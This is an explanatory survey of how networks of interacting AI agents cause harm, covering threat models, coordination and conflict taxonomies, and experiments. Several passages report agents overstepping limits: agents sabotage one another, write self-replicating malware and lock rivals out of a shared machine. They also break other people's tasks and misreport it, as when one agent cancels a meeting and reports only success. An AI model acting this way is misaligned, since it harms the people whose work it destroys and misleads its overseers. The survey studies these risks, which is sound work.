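# Harms from networks of interacting AI agents: the threat models, and how they compare with recursive self-improvement

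## What a network of AI agents is, and what a threat model says about it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or issuing refunds. Most agents today combine a large language model, which plans, with ordinary software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that repeats this loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome, which excludes a system that runs a fixed chain of prompts, even if a language model writes every answer. Companies and individuals now run agents in groups, and a group can do damage that none of its members would do alone.

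A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another. One agent may affect another through a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that one writes and the other reads. The agents can be running copies of the same program, each with its own context. Ten agents that sort ten separate mailboxes do not form a multi-agent system, but they would if they could book meetings in one another's calendars.

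A threat model is an account of how a harm could come about: its source, the steps that lead from the source to the damage, the conditions each step needs, and the damage itself. It is not a forecast, so it can be useful even when the harm it describes is unlikely. It is useful mostly because it identifies the conditions, since removing one of them would stop the sequence. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between a failure mode, which is the mechanism by which a system fails, and a risk, which also includes how probable the failure is and how much harm it would do. Threat models are mostly about the mechanism. The best-known one in AI safety is recursive self-improvement, an older idea in which AI improves AI, the improved AI is better at making the next improvement, and the process may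 end in an intelligence explosion. Threat models for networks of agents start instead from the connections between agents.

### Three ways to connect agents

Some groups of agents are led by an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task into parts, creates other agents (subagents) to do them, and combines the results. *SwarmBench* (2026), which examines how well language models do this job, specifies that the orchestrator creates subagents during the task and sets each one's role, language model, permitted tools, and starting instructions. The subagents then work in parallel and report back. They generally cannot see the whole task, so the orchestrator's mistakes carry over into their work. If it divides the task badly, each subagent may do a good job on the wrong thing.

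Other groups consist of peers that exchange messages. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a feature of its Antigravity software for programmers, runs named agents that divide a task among themselves and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. Peers can also have separate standing jobs. When a company hires someone, its personnel agent may need to coordinate with the agent that opens computer accounts and the agent that sets up pay. None of them has all the information, and if one passes on a mistake that the others accept, the result can look like agreement.

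Agents may also share only an environment, such as a market or a code repository, and send one another nothing directly. One agent changes the environment, and another responds to the change. Two coding agents working for different programmers can undo each other's edits without either having any record that the other exists. Markets are the classic example. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, trace the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden stock-market collapse, to trading algorithms run by competing firms.

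*SwarmBench* reserves the word "swarm" for groups of agents under an orchestrator, while Reid and colleagues (2025) used it for groups with no central control. In a wider sense that covers both, a swarm is a large group of agents that work alongside one another and share what they find, with or without a leader.

### Why safe members do not guarantee a safe group

Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents." The whole subject rests on this claim, which simple arithmetic can show to be true.

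Suppose a company has five customer-service agents, each allowed to grant a customer a credit of up to 100 dollars, and a rule that no customer may receive more than 250 dollars in total. A customer complains to all five agents, each grants 100 dollars, and the customer receives 500. Each agent kept to its own limit, so an inspector who tested them one at a time would have passed all five.

The agents' own rules limit each of the five payments to 100 dollars, so they guarantee only that the total is at most 500 dollars. The company needed it to be at most 250. In general, n agents with a limit of L each can pay out up to nL between them, so individual limits protect a cap C only if nL ≤ C. The company could cut each limit to 50 dollars, but then a customer with one serious complaint could get no more than 50 from the agent handling it. Or it could keep the limits and add a check on the running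 total that blocks any payment that would exceed the cap. This check would be part of the system rather than any one agent, so inspecting a single agent wouldn't reveal whether it was there.

In a threat model of this case, the source of the harm is that the separate limits add up to more than the cap. The steps are the payments. The two necessary conditions are that one customer can reach several agents and that nothing enforces the cap. The damage is the 250 dollars that the company did not mean to spend.

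A group of agents can be better or worse than its members, so an assessment of the members does not guarantee the same result for the group. Several agents that vote on an answer, for example, can correct one another's errors, as Reid and colleagues also point out.

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and two universities, built and ran a case of this kind. Each agent could pay up to 20 dollars without approval, and total payments were capped at 40 dollars per customer per quarter. Five agents (support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation) each handled one contact from the same simulated customer, who asked for compensation and didn't mention earlier payouts. In 47 of 60 runs, their combined payments exceeded the cap, although no single payment exceeded 20 dollars. The study tested ten language models in six runs each, and the agents exceeded the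 cap at least twice with every model.

The study defines a risk specification as a pair, r = (o, φ), where o is an operation that the agents carry out, such as repeated compensation, and φ is a property that the operation must preserve, such as a total within the cap. Each run leaves a trace τ of messages, tool calls and payments, and K stands for the policies, permissions and facts that applied. The function φ(τ, K) equals 1 if the property still holds at the relevant point and 0 if it does not. Because φ depends on the whole trace, one agent's conduct generally doesn't determine whether the property holds.

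A zero is not yet an interaction failure, since one agent that overspends on its own could produce it. Ma and colleagues therefore ask for four things:

- a boundary where the agents' work meets, such as a handoff or a series of payments to one customer
- a contribution from that boundary, which must create, worsen, authorise or let through the violation
- a material effect, meaning that φ really is 0 at the end
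- recorded steps that link the boundary to the effect

The cap failed in 48 runs, and only 47 of those met the test. The definition also separates the failure from success at the task. A customer who receives too much money may be satisfied, so a company that measured only satisfaction would miss the failure.

However, 47 out of 60 is not the rate at which blameless agents do collective harm, because in 33 of the 48 runs that went over the cap, the agent whose payment crossed it could already see the earlier total. In one run, the first three payments came to 40 dollars. The billing agent read that total and paid 10 more, and the service-recovery agent then read 50 and paid another 15. The cap was in an employee handbook that the agents had to search for. The agent that crossed the cap had searched the policy in only six of the 48 runs, and it acknowledged the cap in only one.

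The set-up also encouraged the agents to pay. Payments raised the customer-satisfaction score, which was the stated target for two of the five roles. For many tickets, checking the payment records once took most or all of the time allowed, and a filter stopped the agents from telling one another about past compensation. Even so, a more careful agent could have found the rule, added up the payments and refused. A sceptic can therefore fairly describe many of these runs as single-agent failures that happened to involve several agents. Ma and colleagues count them as interaction failures, which is also fair, because the damage depends on payments that accumulate across roles.

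The researchers had AI agents diagnose the failure and rewrite the workflow's controls, leaving the language model and the task unchanged. In 20 new runs, all on one model, no total went over the cap. The test was small, but it shows that a company can fix this sort of failure without waiting for better agents. The pure case, in which no agent could find out about the others' payments, needs no experiment because simple arithmetic shows that the total can exceed the cap.

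### Where the idea came from

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) is an early classification of failures that need more than one agent. One of its classes, accidental steering, resembles the credit cap example. Several agents each push some quantity upwards, agent i by αᵢ, and harm begins when the total push exceeds a threshold a. Every αᵢ is smaller than a, so no agent can cause the harm alone, but their sum is larger. None of the agents needs bad intent or any knowledge of the others. But in Manheim's definition the failing agent damages its own goal, whereas in the credit example the agents' scores go up and the company bears the harm. Manheim thought that multi-agent failures were already happening, largely unnoticed, while safety research concentrated on single agents.

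Critch and Krueger were concerned with human extinction, and they sorted research by how many people and how many AI systems were involved. "Single/single" meant one person delegating to one system, and "multi/multi" meant many people delegating to many systems. Most technical safety work at the time was single/single. They argued that the world would soon have many powerful systems and many people controlling them, because whoever builds a powerful system has reason to sell copies, rivals have reason to reproduce it, and outsiders will want a share in controlling it. They called this the multiplicity thesis, and concluded from it that a catastrophe could arise from the combined behaviour of many systems without being traceable to any one of them. They did not claim to know whether human institutions would cope. They cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy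 the ozone layer, as a reason for hope, and the flash crash as a reason for concern.

In the same year, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) focused instead on what people and machines stood to gain. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, they proposed a field of research on how AI can help both improve their joint welfare. They argued that much work had gone into the intelligence of individual systems, and that it was time to work on social intelligence, the ability of groups to solve problems together. This requires understanding of other agents, communication, commitments that others can rely on, and institutions. They also noted that agents can use the same skills to exclude or coerce others. The Cooperative AI Foundation followed in 2025 with a taxonomy of the risks.

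### What changed by 2026

The early papers relied on examples such as toy models, poker programs and self-driving cars that might one day negotiate for parking spaces. The groups of agents that people run today are larger and do more. One reason is that agents working in parallel can outperform a single agent. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, cites a research tool from the AI company Anthropic in which a group of agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own test, though the models had to process 3.75 times as much text. At that time engineers mostly wrote the agents' roles by hand. Epoch AI expected developers to train models to create and coordinate other agents themselves instead.

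Some developers have since done so. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) recounts how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 as an orchestrator that can create up to 100 subagents. The training rewarded performance on the task, with extra credit for parallel work and for finishing, and Moonshot phased out the extra credit as training went on. The next version, K2.6, can run 300 subagents. According to ClawBeat's *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), a summary of a newsletter article, a swarm of thousands of OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. People set the high-level goals and changed the direction once, while the agents organised themselves and sent 2.7 million messages. Smaller developers can train agents for this too. Hugging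 Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a guide from a company that hosts open AI models, includes a training example that costs roughly 50 dollars.

In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of ordinary businesses, including online marketplaces, insurers and financial companies, and found that few had deliberately built systems of connected agents. The main exception was coding assistants that create their own helpers. Where a customer-service system had several agents, usually one handed the whole case to the next, and often only one was active at a time, so failures caused by interaction had little opportunity to occur. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published the same month as those findings, calls an increase in real-world interaction between agents "imminent". The consultations also noted that office agents working for different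 people in one organisation may already be interacting, without anyone having planned it, through shared documents, calendars and code.

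## Three kinds of cause: coordination failure, capability and governance failure

Suppose twelve delivery firms in one city each use an AI agent to route their vans. One morning the main bridge reopens after a lorry breakdown. All twelve agents read the same live traffic map, and within a minute each sends its 50 vans to the bridge. The junctions there can carry 300 vans in half an hour. When 600 arrive together, the junctions jam, and for two hours buses and ambulances cannot get through. The ring road was clear the whole time and would have added 20 minutes to each van's trip.

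The jam has at least three explanations. It was a coordination failure because the agents' choices fitted together badly. It was also a capability-driven risk, because the agents could move 600 vans at once, which human dispatchers phoning drivers one by one could not have done. And it was a governance failure, because the city had the power to make fleets book crossing times but had never used it. These three categories are useful for working out what would have prevented a harm, though they are not an established taxonomy.

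### The removal test

To apply the tool, change one thing about the situation, leave the rest alone, and work out whether the harm would still have happened. There are three changes to try:

- **Coordination:** the same agents, with the same abilities and under the same rules, fit their actions together properly.
- **Capability:** the group is less able, and can do no more than whoever did the job before.
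- **Governance:** somebody applies a rule that already existed or was feasible at the time.

If changing something makes the harm disappear, that thing was one of its causes. Lawyers use a similar "but for" test to decide whether an act caused an injury.

Any one of the three changes would have prevented the jam. If six of the agents had chosen the ring road, only 300 vans would have come to the bridge. Human dispatchers would have needed perhaps two hours to redirect 600 vans, or 150 every half hour. A booking system would have stopped taking bookings at 300 vans. The classes therefore describe causes, and a single event can have all three. Anyone who counted coordination failures, capability-driven harms and governance failures separately would count this jam three times.

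Other harms pass fewer tests. Suppose the human dispatchers would have heard on the radio that the bridge was open, and could have told all their drivers at once. Then the less able group would have caused the same jam, so capability isn't a cause. Or suppose that a single agent routes all 600 vans and misjudges the bridge. This can't be a coordination failure, because the agent has nobody to coordinate with, but capability or governance failure may still be a cause.

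These tests depend on how three terms are defined. "Properly" has to mean that agents cooperate when the people affected need them to, and act independently when those people need that instead. Otherwise a price-fixing ring would count as a coordination success. "Less able" needs a baseline, because agents that can do nothing do no harm, so without one every harm would pass the capability test. "Feasible" is the vaguest of the three. With hindsight someone can always think of a rule that would have prevented the harm, such as a city ban on vans, so it is fairer to count only rules that somebody had the authority and information to apply without undue burden. People will disagree about which rules those are, so the governance test is the least certain.

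The change also has to apply to the whole group. Removing any one firm's vans still leaves 550 at the bridge, and the jam is just as bad, so testing each firm separately would suggest that nobody caused it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, make the same point about technology in general, that often the risk would hardly change if one person or system behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They also point out that each way of thinking about risk implies a "policy counterfactual", an idea of what somebody should have changed, which is the closest published idea to the removal test.

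A change that would have prevented this jam may not prevent the next one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that, for much larger harms too, blocking a necessary step makes one pathway less likely but may leave others open.

Reid and colleagues (2026) also let one failure have several risk factors, and one risk factor contribute to several failures. They discuss failures in how agents interact separately from failures in the practices that govern them, such as oversight and authorisation, which comes close to two of the three classes here. They also show that who can fix a problem depends on who governs the agents. If one company owned all twelve routing agents, it could fix the problem alone. Twelve firms on a shared delivery platform could fix it through the platform's terms. Twelve firms with no agreement between them would need the city to act, or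 a standard they all chose to adopt.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, contains the most widely used taxonomy of failures between agents. The taxonomy sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how the agents' goals relate to one another.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, meaning that they rank all the outcomes identically. Two agents that are each trying to get the last parking space do not have the same goal in this sense. If one company owned all twelve fleets, it would not matter to any agent which six took the ring road. They would only have to agree on six, and if they could communicate, one agent could announce a plan and the rest could follow it, since none would have a reason to lie.

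Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals partly differ. With twelve rival firms, each agent would prefer that another take the ring road. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome in such a setting that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off, so conflict doesn't require hostility. The jam fits this definition because it delays every fleet by two hours, while sending six fleets round would delay those six by only 20 minutes and the others not at all.

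Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. For example, the agents of the three biggest firms might learn to keep the loading bays near the bridge full by parking their own vans there in shifts, so that a new competitor can't deliver. The streets would be blocked again, this time because the agents cooperate well. The taxonomy has no category for agents that people want to cooperate but whose goals are completely opposed, because agents have nothing to gain by cooperating if one's gain is always another's loss.

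In one of the report's own experiments, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to pull over for emergency vehicles, one to the right and the other to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment shows that two agents can share a goal and each follow a sound rule, yet still block an emergency vehicle because their rules conflict. It doesn't measure how often real agents will have incompatible habits, because the researchers built the conflict into the training.

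The right remedy depends on which of the three is involved. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They say conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats only miscoordination as a "proper failure", which engineers can fix with shared standards and better error handling. It describes conflict and collusion as consequences of agents maximising their own utility. That is a good reason not to rely on better software alone for the rival fleets. But people set many of the agents' incentives, and if the city charged for crossing at busy times, the same selfish agents would spread out their crossings.

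The taxonomy was in use by late 2026. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) tests rules in a simulated society of agents and classifies crime in that society as conflict. It also reports that an Anthropic study of Claude models contains examples of all three failures.

The taxonomy leaves a good deal out, though. Hammond and colleagues mark which of the three failures each of their 13 case studies illustrates, and five illustrate none. One of the five is the flash crash of 2010. They add that trading algorithms contributed to the fall but, according to later studies, did not cause it. The taxonomy misses some cases because it sorts failures by goals, and some groups fail because of how their members are connected, or because the members are incompetent or easy to attack. Hammond and colleagues cover these cases with a second list.

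### The seven risk factors

The second list gives conditions that make failures more likely, mostly regardless of what the agents want. For example, a lack of information can lead to miscoordination among agents that share a goal and to conflict among agents whose goals differ. Hammond and colleagues say the list is incomplete and its items overlap. The table shows how each item applies to the city and which of the three classes it is closest to.

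| Risk factor | What it means | In the city | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't, and may have reason to hide them | No agent knows where the other fleets are going | Coordination |
| Network effects | Errors spread along the links between agents, and a small change in the links can alter the whole group's behaviour | One mistake on the shared map misleads all twelve fleets | Coordination |
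| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of developers and users, favours agents with harmful habits | Firms keep whichever software gets across the bridge first | None fits well |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops | Every van turns back, the bridge clears, and every van returns | Coordination and capability |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats | No agent will go round today because a rival promises to do so tomorrow | Coordination |
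| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has | One agent predicts the traffic lights, another times the vans, and together they can hold a junction | Capability, in part |
| Multi-agent security | Large numbers of agents give attackers new methods and new targets | A forged road report sends every fleet into one street | Capability and governance |

Selection pressures fit badly into these three categories because they act before the events that the coordination test examines. That test keeps the agents as they are and changes only how their actions fit together on the day, while selection pressures explain how the agents came to be that way. If firms have spent three years replacing routing software that yields to other vehicles with software that rarely does, changing that morning's routes would not remove this cause of the jam. One could call it a governance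 failure because somebody should have regulated how firms train and choose their agents, but that requires a very loose reading of "feasible".

Emergent agency includes both emergent abilities and emergent goals. Emergent abilities belong with capability. Making the agents work together better may increase the danger, since it comes from how well they combine. Emergent goals are harder to classify. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that together push users' politics in one direction, although each program only filters unwanted content or tries to keep people on the site. It isn't clear what one would remove to get rid of a goal that no individual program has. They acknowledge that the subject is speculative, and emergent agency is the only risk factor for which they give no separate case study.

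Hammond and colleagues include no counterpart to governance failure among their three failures or seven factors. They discuss rules, liability and testing at length, but mostly as remedies. They say their perspective is mainly technical. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), a study of AI agents at work, criticises recent taxonomies, including theirs, for treating agents as purely technical systems. The second-largest category in the study's own classification, with 21.3% of the risks, is the erosion of people's skills and their capacity to oversee the agents. The city would also have this problem if, after a few years of automated routing, no dispatcher remembered how to clear a jam by phone.

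### Other ways to sort the same harm

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, most people divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. They added a third category, structure, meaning the incentives and surroundings that push even careful people towards harm. Their main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed someone in 2018. The car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. More engineers might have helped, but they would not have removed that pressure.

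The traffic jam is structural in this sense because nobody misused anything and each agent worked as designed. The category's weakness is that it is broad. Incentives play some part in nearly every harm, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that a category for risks where they are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. People also disagree about what the labels imply about blame. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarks that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds to him as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. On that reading, calling the traffic jam structural would imply that the city officials who never set up the booking system were not at fault.

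*TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell's taxonomy of AI risks to whole societies, centres on accountability. It sorts harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted as a single group, and whether they acted deliberately. The six resulting types range from harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, through effects that are bigger or worse than the makers expected and harm from makers who do not care, to deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The types are meant to cover every possible case, but Critch and Russell point out that this alone is worth little, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

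They give an example close to the routing case. A bot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park gives that person a pleasant walk, but a million copies doing the same would make the park unbearable. They conclude that a system should behave more cautiously the more copies of it are running, which requires each copy to know roughly how many others there are. This is good practical advice for the twelve fleets. As a way to sort causes, however, the scheme oddly puts the same jam, with the same vans and junctions, in different categories depending on who wrote the software. If the twelve firms each wrote their own, the jam belongs with the flash crash under diffuse responsibility, but if they all bought it from one supplier, it counts as an effect bigger than its maker expected. The scheme helps in deciding whom to hold responsible, but much less in finding out how the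 harm happened.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. The jam doesn't fit naturally into any of them, although one could describe it as an organisational accident in twelve organisations at once. Hammond and colleagues observe that the overview treats multi-agent risk largely as competition between firms or states, so it mostly leaves out harm from the way agents interact. It does cover malice, which the removal test handles poorly. If someone orders a swarm to block the bridge, that person is plainly a cause, but none of the three classes includes them. The test can only identify what made the attack possible and what might have stopped it.

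*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, is the closest in subject. It covers harm that affects a large part of society and arises from interaction between agents, and it counts people and organisations as agents. It derives patterns from two scenarios, a power grid and a welfare system. These patterns include trading agents that all follow one another and agents that end up scoring citizens although nobody designed a scoring system. The study includes slow damage, which is easy to miss when one starts from incidents, as well as sudden blackouts. The scenarios are constructed, so they show what could happen but give little idea of how often it does. The study defines emergence as behaviour that one cannot deduce from the single components. This definition may exclude the jam, because anyone who knew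 the twelve routing plans could have predicted it by adding up the vans.

Ma and colleagues sort 13 risks inside a company by the property that the agents' work should preserve, such as a shared spending limit or a fair allocation of resources. This helps an auditor, who can check the records for each property, but it is less useful for explaining why a property failed.

### Two meanings of "coordination failure"

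In much writing on AI risk, the parties that fail to coordinate are companies or governments. Sienicki and Sienicki use "coordination failures" in this sense, alongside unsafe deployment and fragmented responsibility. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the same problem as a race in which competition drives developers to deploy unsafe systems, although this is in nobody's interest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has separate headings for race dynamics and collective action problems.

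The two meanings are easy to confuse because both can involve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *TASRA* applies this model both to AI systems and to teams of people and AI. Rival routing agents can face such a dilemma over the bridge. The firms that own them can face another if each would like six more months to test its software but releases it now because the others will.

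These two failures need different remedies. The agents make their choices in seconds, and a shared booking protocol could fix their problem by the following week. The firms decide over months, and changing their decisions takes a regulator, an industry agreement or, between states, a treaty. Under the removal test, the firms' dilemma is a governance failure because they lack a rule that binds them all. It is clearer to call their problem a race and keep "coordination failure" for the agents' problem.

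The race can also hide the coordination failure. Hammond and colleagues note that developers may have to test their agents together, since the agents will interact once deployed, but that commercial secrecy could hinder this. Tests of one fleet at a time would miss both the jam and the overspending by the five customer-service agents.

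## Miscoordination and conflict between agents

Suppose two AI agents at a company add orders to the same sales file. Each has to choose whether to write dates with the day or the month first. Either format works, but a file that mixes the two is useless. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, call this a coordination game. Each cell in the table gives agent A's payoff and then agent B's.

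| | B writes the day first | B writes the month first |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes the day first** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A writes the month first** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agents have the same goal, but neither can work out which format to use from that goal alone. If A expects B to write the day first with probability p, then writing the day first is worth p to A and writing the month first is worth 1 − p. A should therefore write the day first if p is more than one half, but B's choice depends in the same way on what B expects of A. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent gains by changing its choice alone, and their payoffs are equal. If n agents choose at random, they all match with probability (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹, which is one half for two agents and about 1 in 500 for ten.

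Agents can solve a coordination problem with a single message or with a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that stands out enough for each side to expect the other to pick it. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested how well language models coordinate without messages. In its simulations, each robot in a group of two to six had to reach a different goal on a grid. When several robots chose the same goal, each robot's own copy of a language model picked which robot should have it. Across 8,511 such clashes, the share in which all the copies agreed at the first attempt ranged from 60.6% for the weakest of seven models to 99.0% for the best.

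These clashes can be easier to resolve than the date problem, because one agreement may be better than another. In one example, the first robot is 3 steps from the disputed goal and 5 from its second choice, while the second robot is 4 steps from the disputed goal and 8 from its second choice. If the first robot takes the disputed goal, the team needs 8 steps to finish, and if the second takes it, the team needs 5. Copies of one model that all have access to these distances can make the same calculation and don't need a convention.

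### Agents that build software together

Programmers make many arbitrary choices, such as the date format, and these choices must fit together for a large program to work. Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents in a swarm shared a forum and a code repository. They changed the shared program through pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only when someone merges them into the main version. All the agents in a swarm ran the same Claude model. The experiment covered five models from the Sonnet, Opus and Mythos lines, of which Mythos is the most capable.

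With the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposals merged into the program fell steeply as the swarms grew. Swarms of 80 agents opened 876 proposals with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and closed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their proposals, but they hardly worked together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on, so there was little opportunity for conflict. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their proposals while also sharing files to any real extent. Anthropic also tried assigning agents to teams and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference.

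It is debatable whether agents are failing when they divide up files to avoid conflicts. Human programmers do the same, and it works well when the parts of a program have clear boundaries. The experiment can't settle the question because all the games were bad, with unplayable speeds and baffling interfaces. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste. If that is right, a better-coordinated swarm might have built an equally bad game.

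Merged proposals are also an imperfect measure of coordination, since two changes can merge without a reported conflict and still not work together. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of paired coding agents, includes a case in which one agent rewrote a section where its partner had added two functions. The merge produced no conflicts, but the functions were gone and the program failed to load. The agents had exchanged messages, and the one that rewrote the section had predicted a clean merge. In another case, an agent warned its partner not to duplicate its work, but the partner duplicated it anyway, and the merged program kept the partner's faulty version. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to catch changes that merge cleanly but fail in combination because each agent worked from out-of-date information.

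Coordination also depends on whether the task can be divided. When Anthropic's engineers had parallel Claude agents work on a compiler, the agents did well as long as there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes.

### When each agent's best choice makes everyone worse off

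Now suppose two rival shops each have an agent that sends jobs to the same server. An agent can ask for a slot sparingly or constantly. An agent that asks constantly wins slots from a rival that asks sparingly, but if both ask constantly, the server spends much of its time refusing requests. The payoffs below, taken from the experiments in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), make this a prisoner's dilemma.

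| | B asks sparingly | B asks constantly |
|---|---|---|
| **A asks sparingly** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A asks constantly** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B asks sparingly, A gets 3 by asking constantly and 2 by asking sparingly. If B asks constantly, A gets 1 by asking constantly and 0 by asking sparingly. Asking constantly is one point better for A in either case, and the same is true for B. Both therefore ask constantly and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by asking sparingly. Exchanging messages doesn't solve this on its own, because an agent that promises to ask sparingly still gains by breaking its promise.

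Another of Anthropic's experiments resembles this story. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and some had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Nearly all of these requests were wasted, but Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs orderly agents would have completed, so we can't tell how much work was lost. This is miscoordination if the agents share one owner who cares only about the total number of jobs, and they could solve it by agreeing on a queue. If they serve rival owners, it is conflict, because each agent has a reason to jump the queue. A cap on requests per agent, which many web services already impose, would help in both cases.

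Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, and each player cooperates until the other defects (makes the selfish choice), then always defects. Continued cooperation brings 2 in every round, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) on average. Defecting brings 3 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is one half or more. If both players know which round is the last, however, neither can be punished for defecting in it, so selfish players defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

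Language models only partly follow this logic. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran ten-round games and told the models the number of rounds in advance. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten.

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. Anthropic reports this in one sentence, without giving the payoffs or the number of rounds, so it is better as an illustration than as a measurement. The strategy is flawed because, with the payoffs in the table, defecting earns 3 only while the other player is still cooperating, and if both defect at once, each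 gets 1. Two copies that always make the same choice can get only 2 each or 1 each, so they would have good reason to cooperate if they took their similarity into account.

### One program, three languages

In its conflict experiment, Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to rewrite the same Python program, which ran on a shared machine. Each copy had to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

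With every model, the agents quickly took the others to be obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They shut down one another's programs, disguised their own, and locked one another out of the machine. Some of the code they wrote for this was self-replicating malware. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- force, where an agent won by locking the others out
- passivity, where all but one of the agents refused to go on
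- truce, where all three agreed on a way to end the conflict
- no settlement within the four hours

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or, in dozens of cases, were still unsettled when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached a settlement within two hours. About 118 of Mythos 5's 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. In many successful episodes, the agents realized that the others had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They then removed their malicious code, left written apologies, and asked for a human to decide.

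The experiment is weak evidence of how often agents will fight in practice. Anthropic made the instructions incompatible, so at most one agent could do what its user had asked, and it gave the agents enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out. An ordinary company could have avoided the fight by letting only one agent install new versions of the program. But the set-up is plausible, because it requires only two managers who unknowingly give contradictory orders. Anthropic writes that a behaviour it had observed in real deployment inspired the experiment, but it doesn't describe the behaviour or say how common it was.

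Other developers' models also damage existing work to complete their own tasks. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from six families on 268 cases in which an agent's task needed something that another task was already using, such as disk space, a locked file or a meeting room. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and broke the other one. One model, asked to book a room for eight people, cancelled a team's regular meeting to get the room and then reported only that the booking had succeeded. The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they deliberately interfered anyway. A sentence asking them not to affect existing work lowered the rate of broken tasks by only about six percentage points.

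*ClashBench* also uses deliberately built conflicts, and it describes itself as a stress test that can't estimate how often such incidents happen. It supports only part of Anthropic's result, that agents will often damage someone else's work to finish their own. It doesn't show whether two agents would escalate or make peace, because the other task was an ordinary program or booking that couldn't fight back.

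### Do more capable models settle conflicts, or only act faster?

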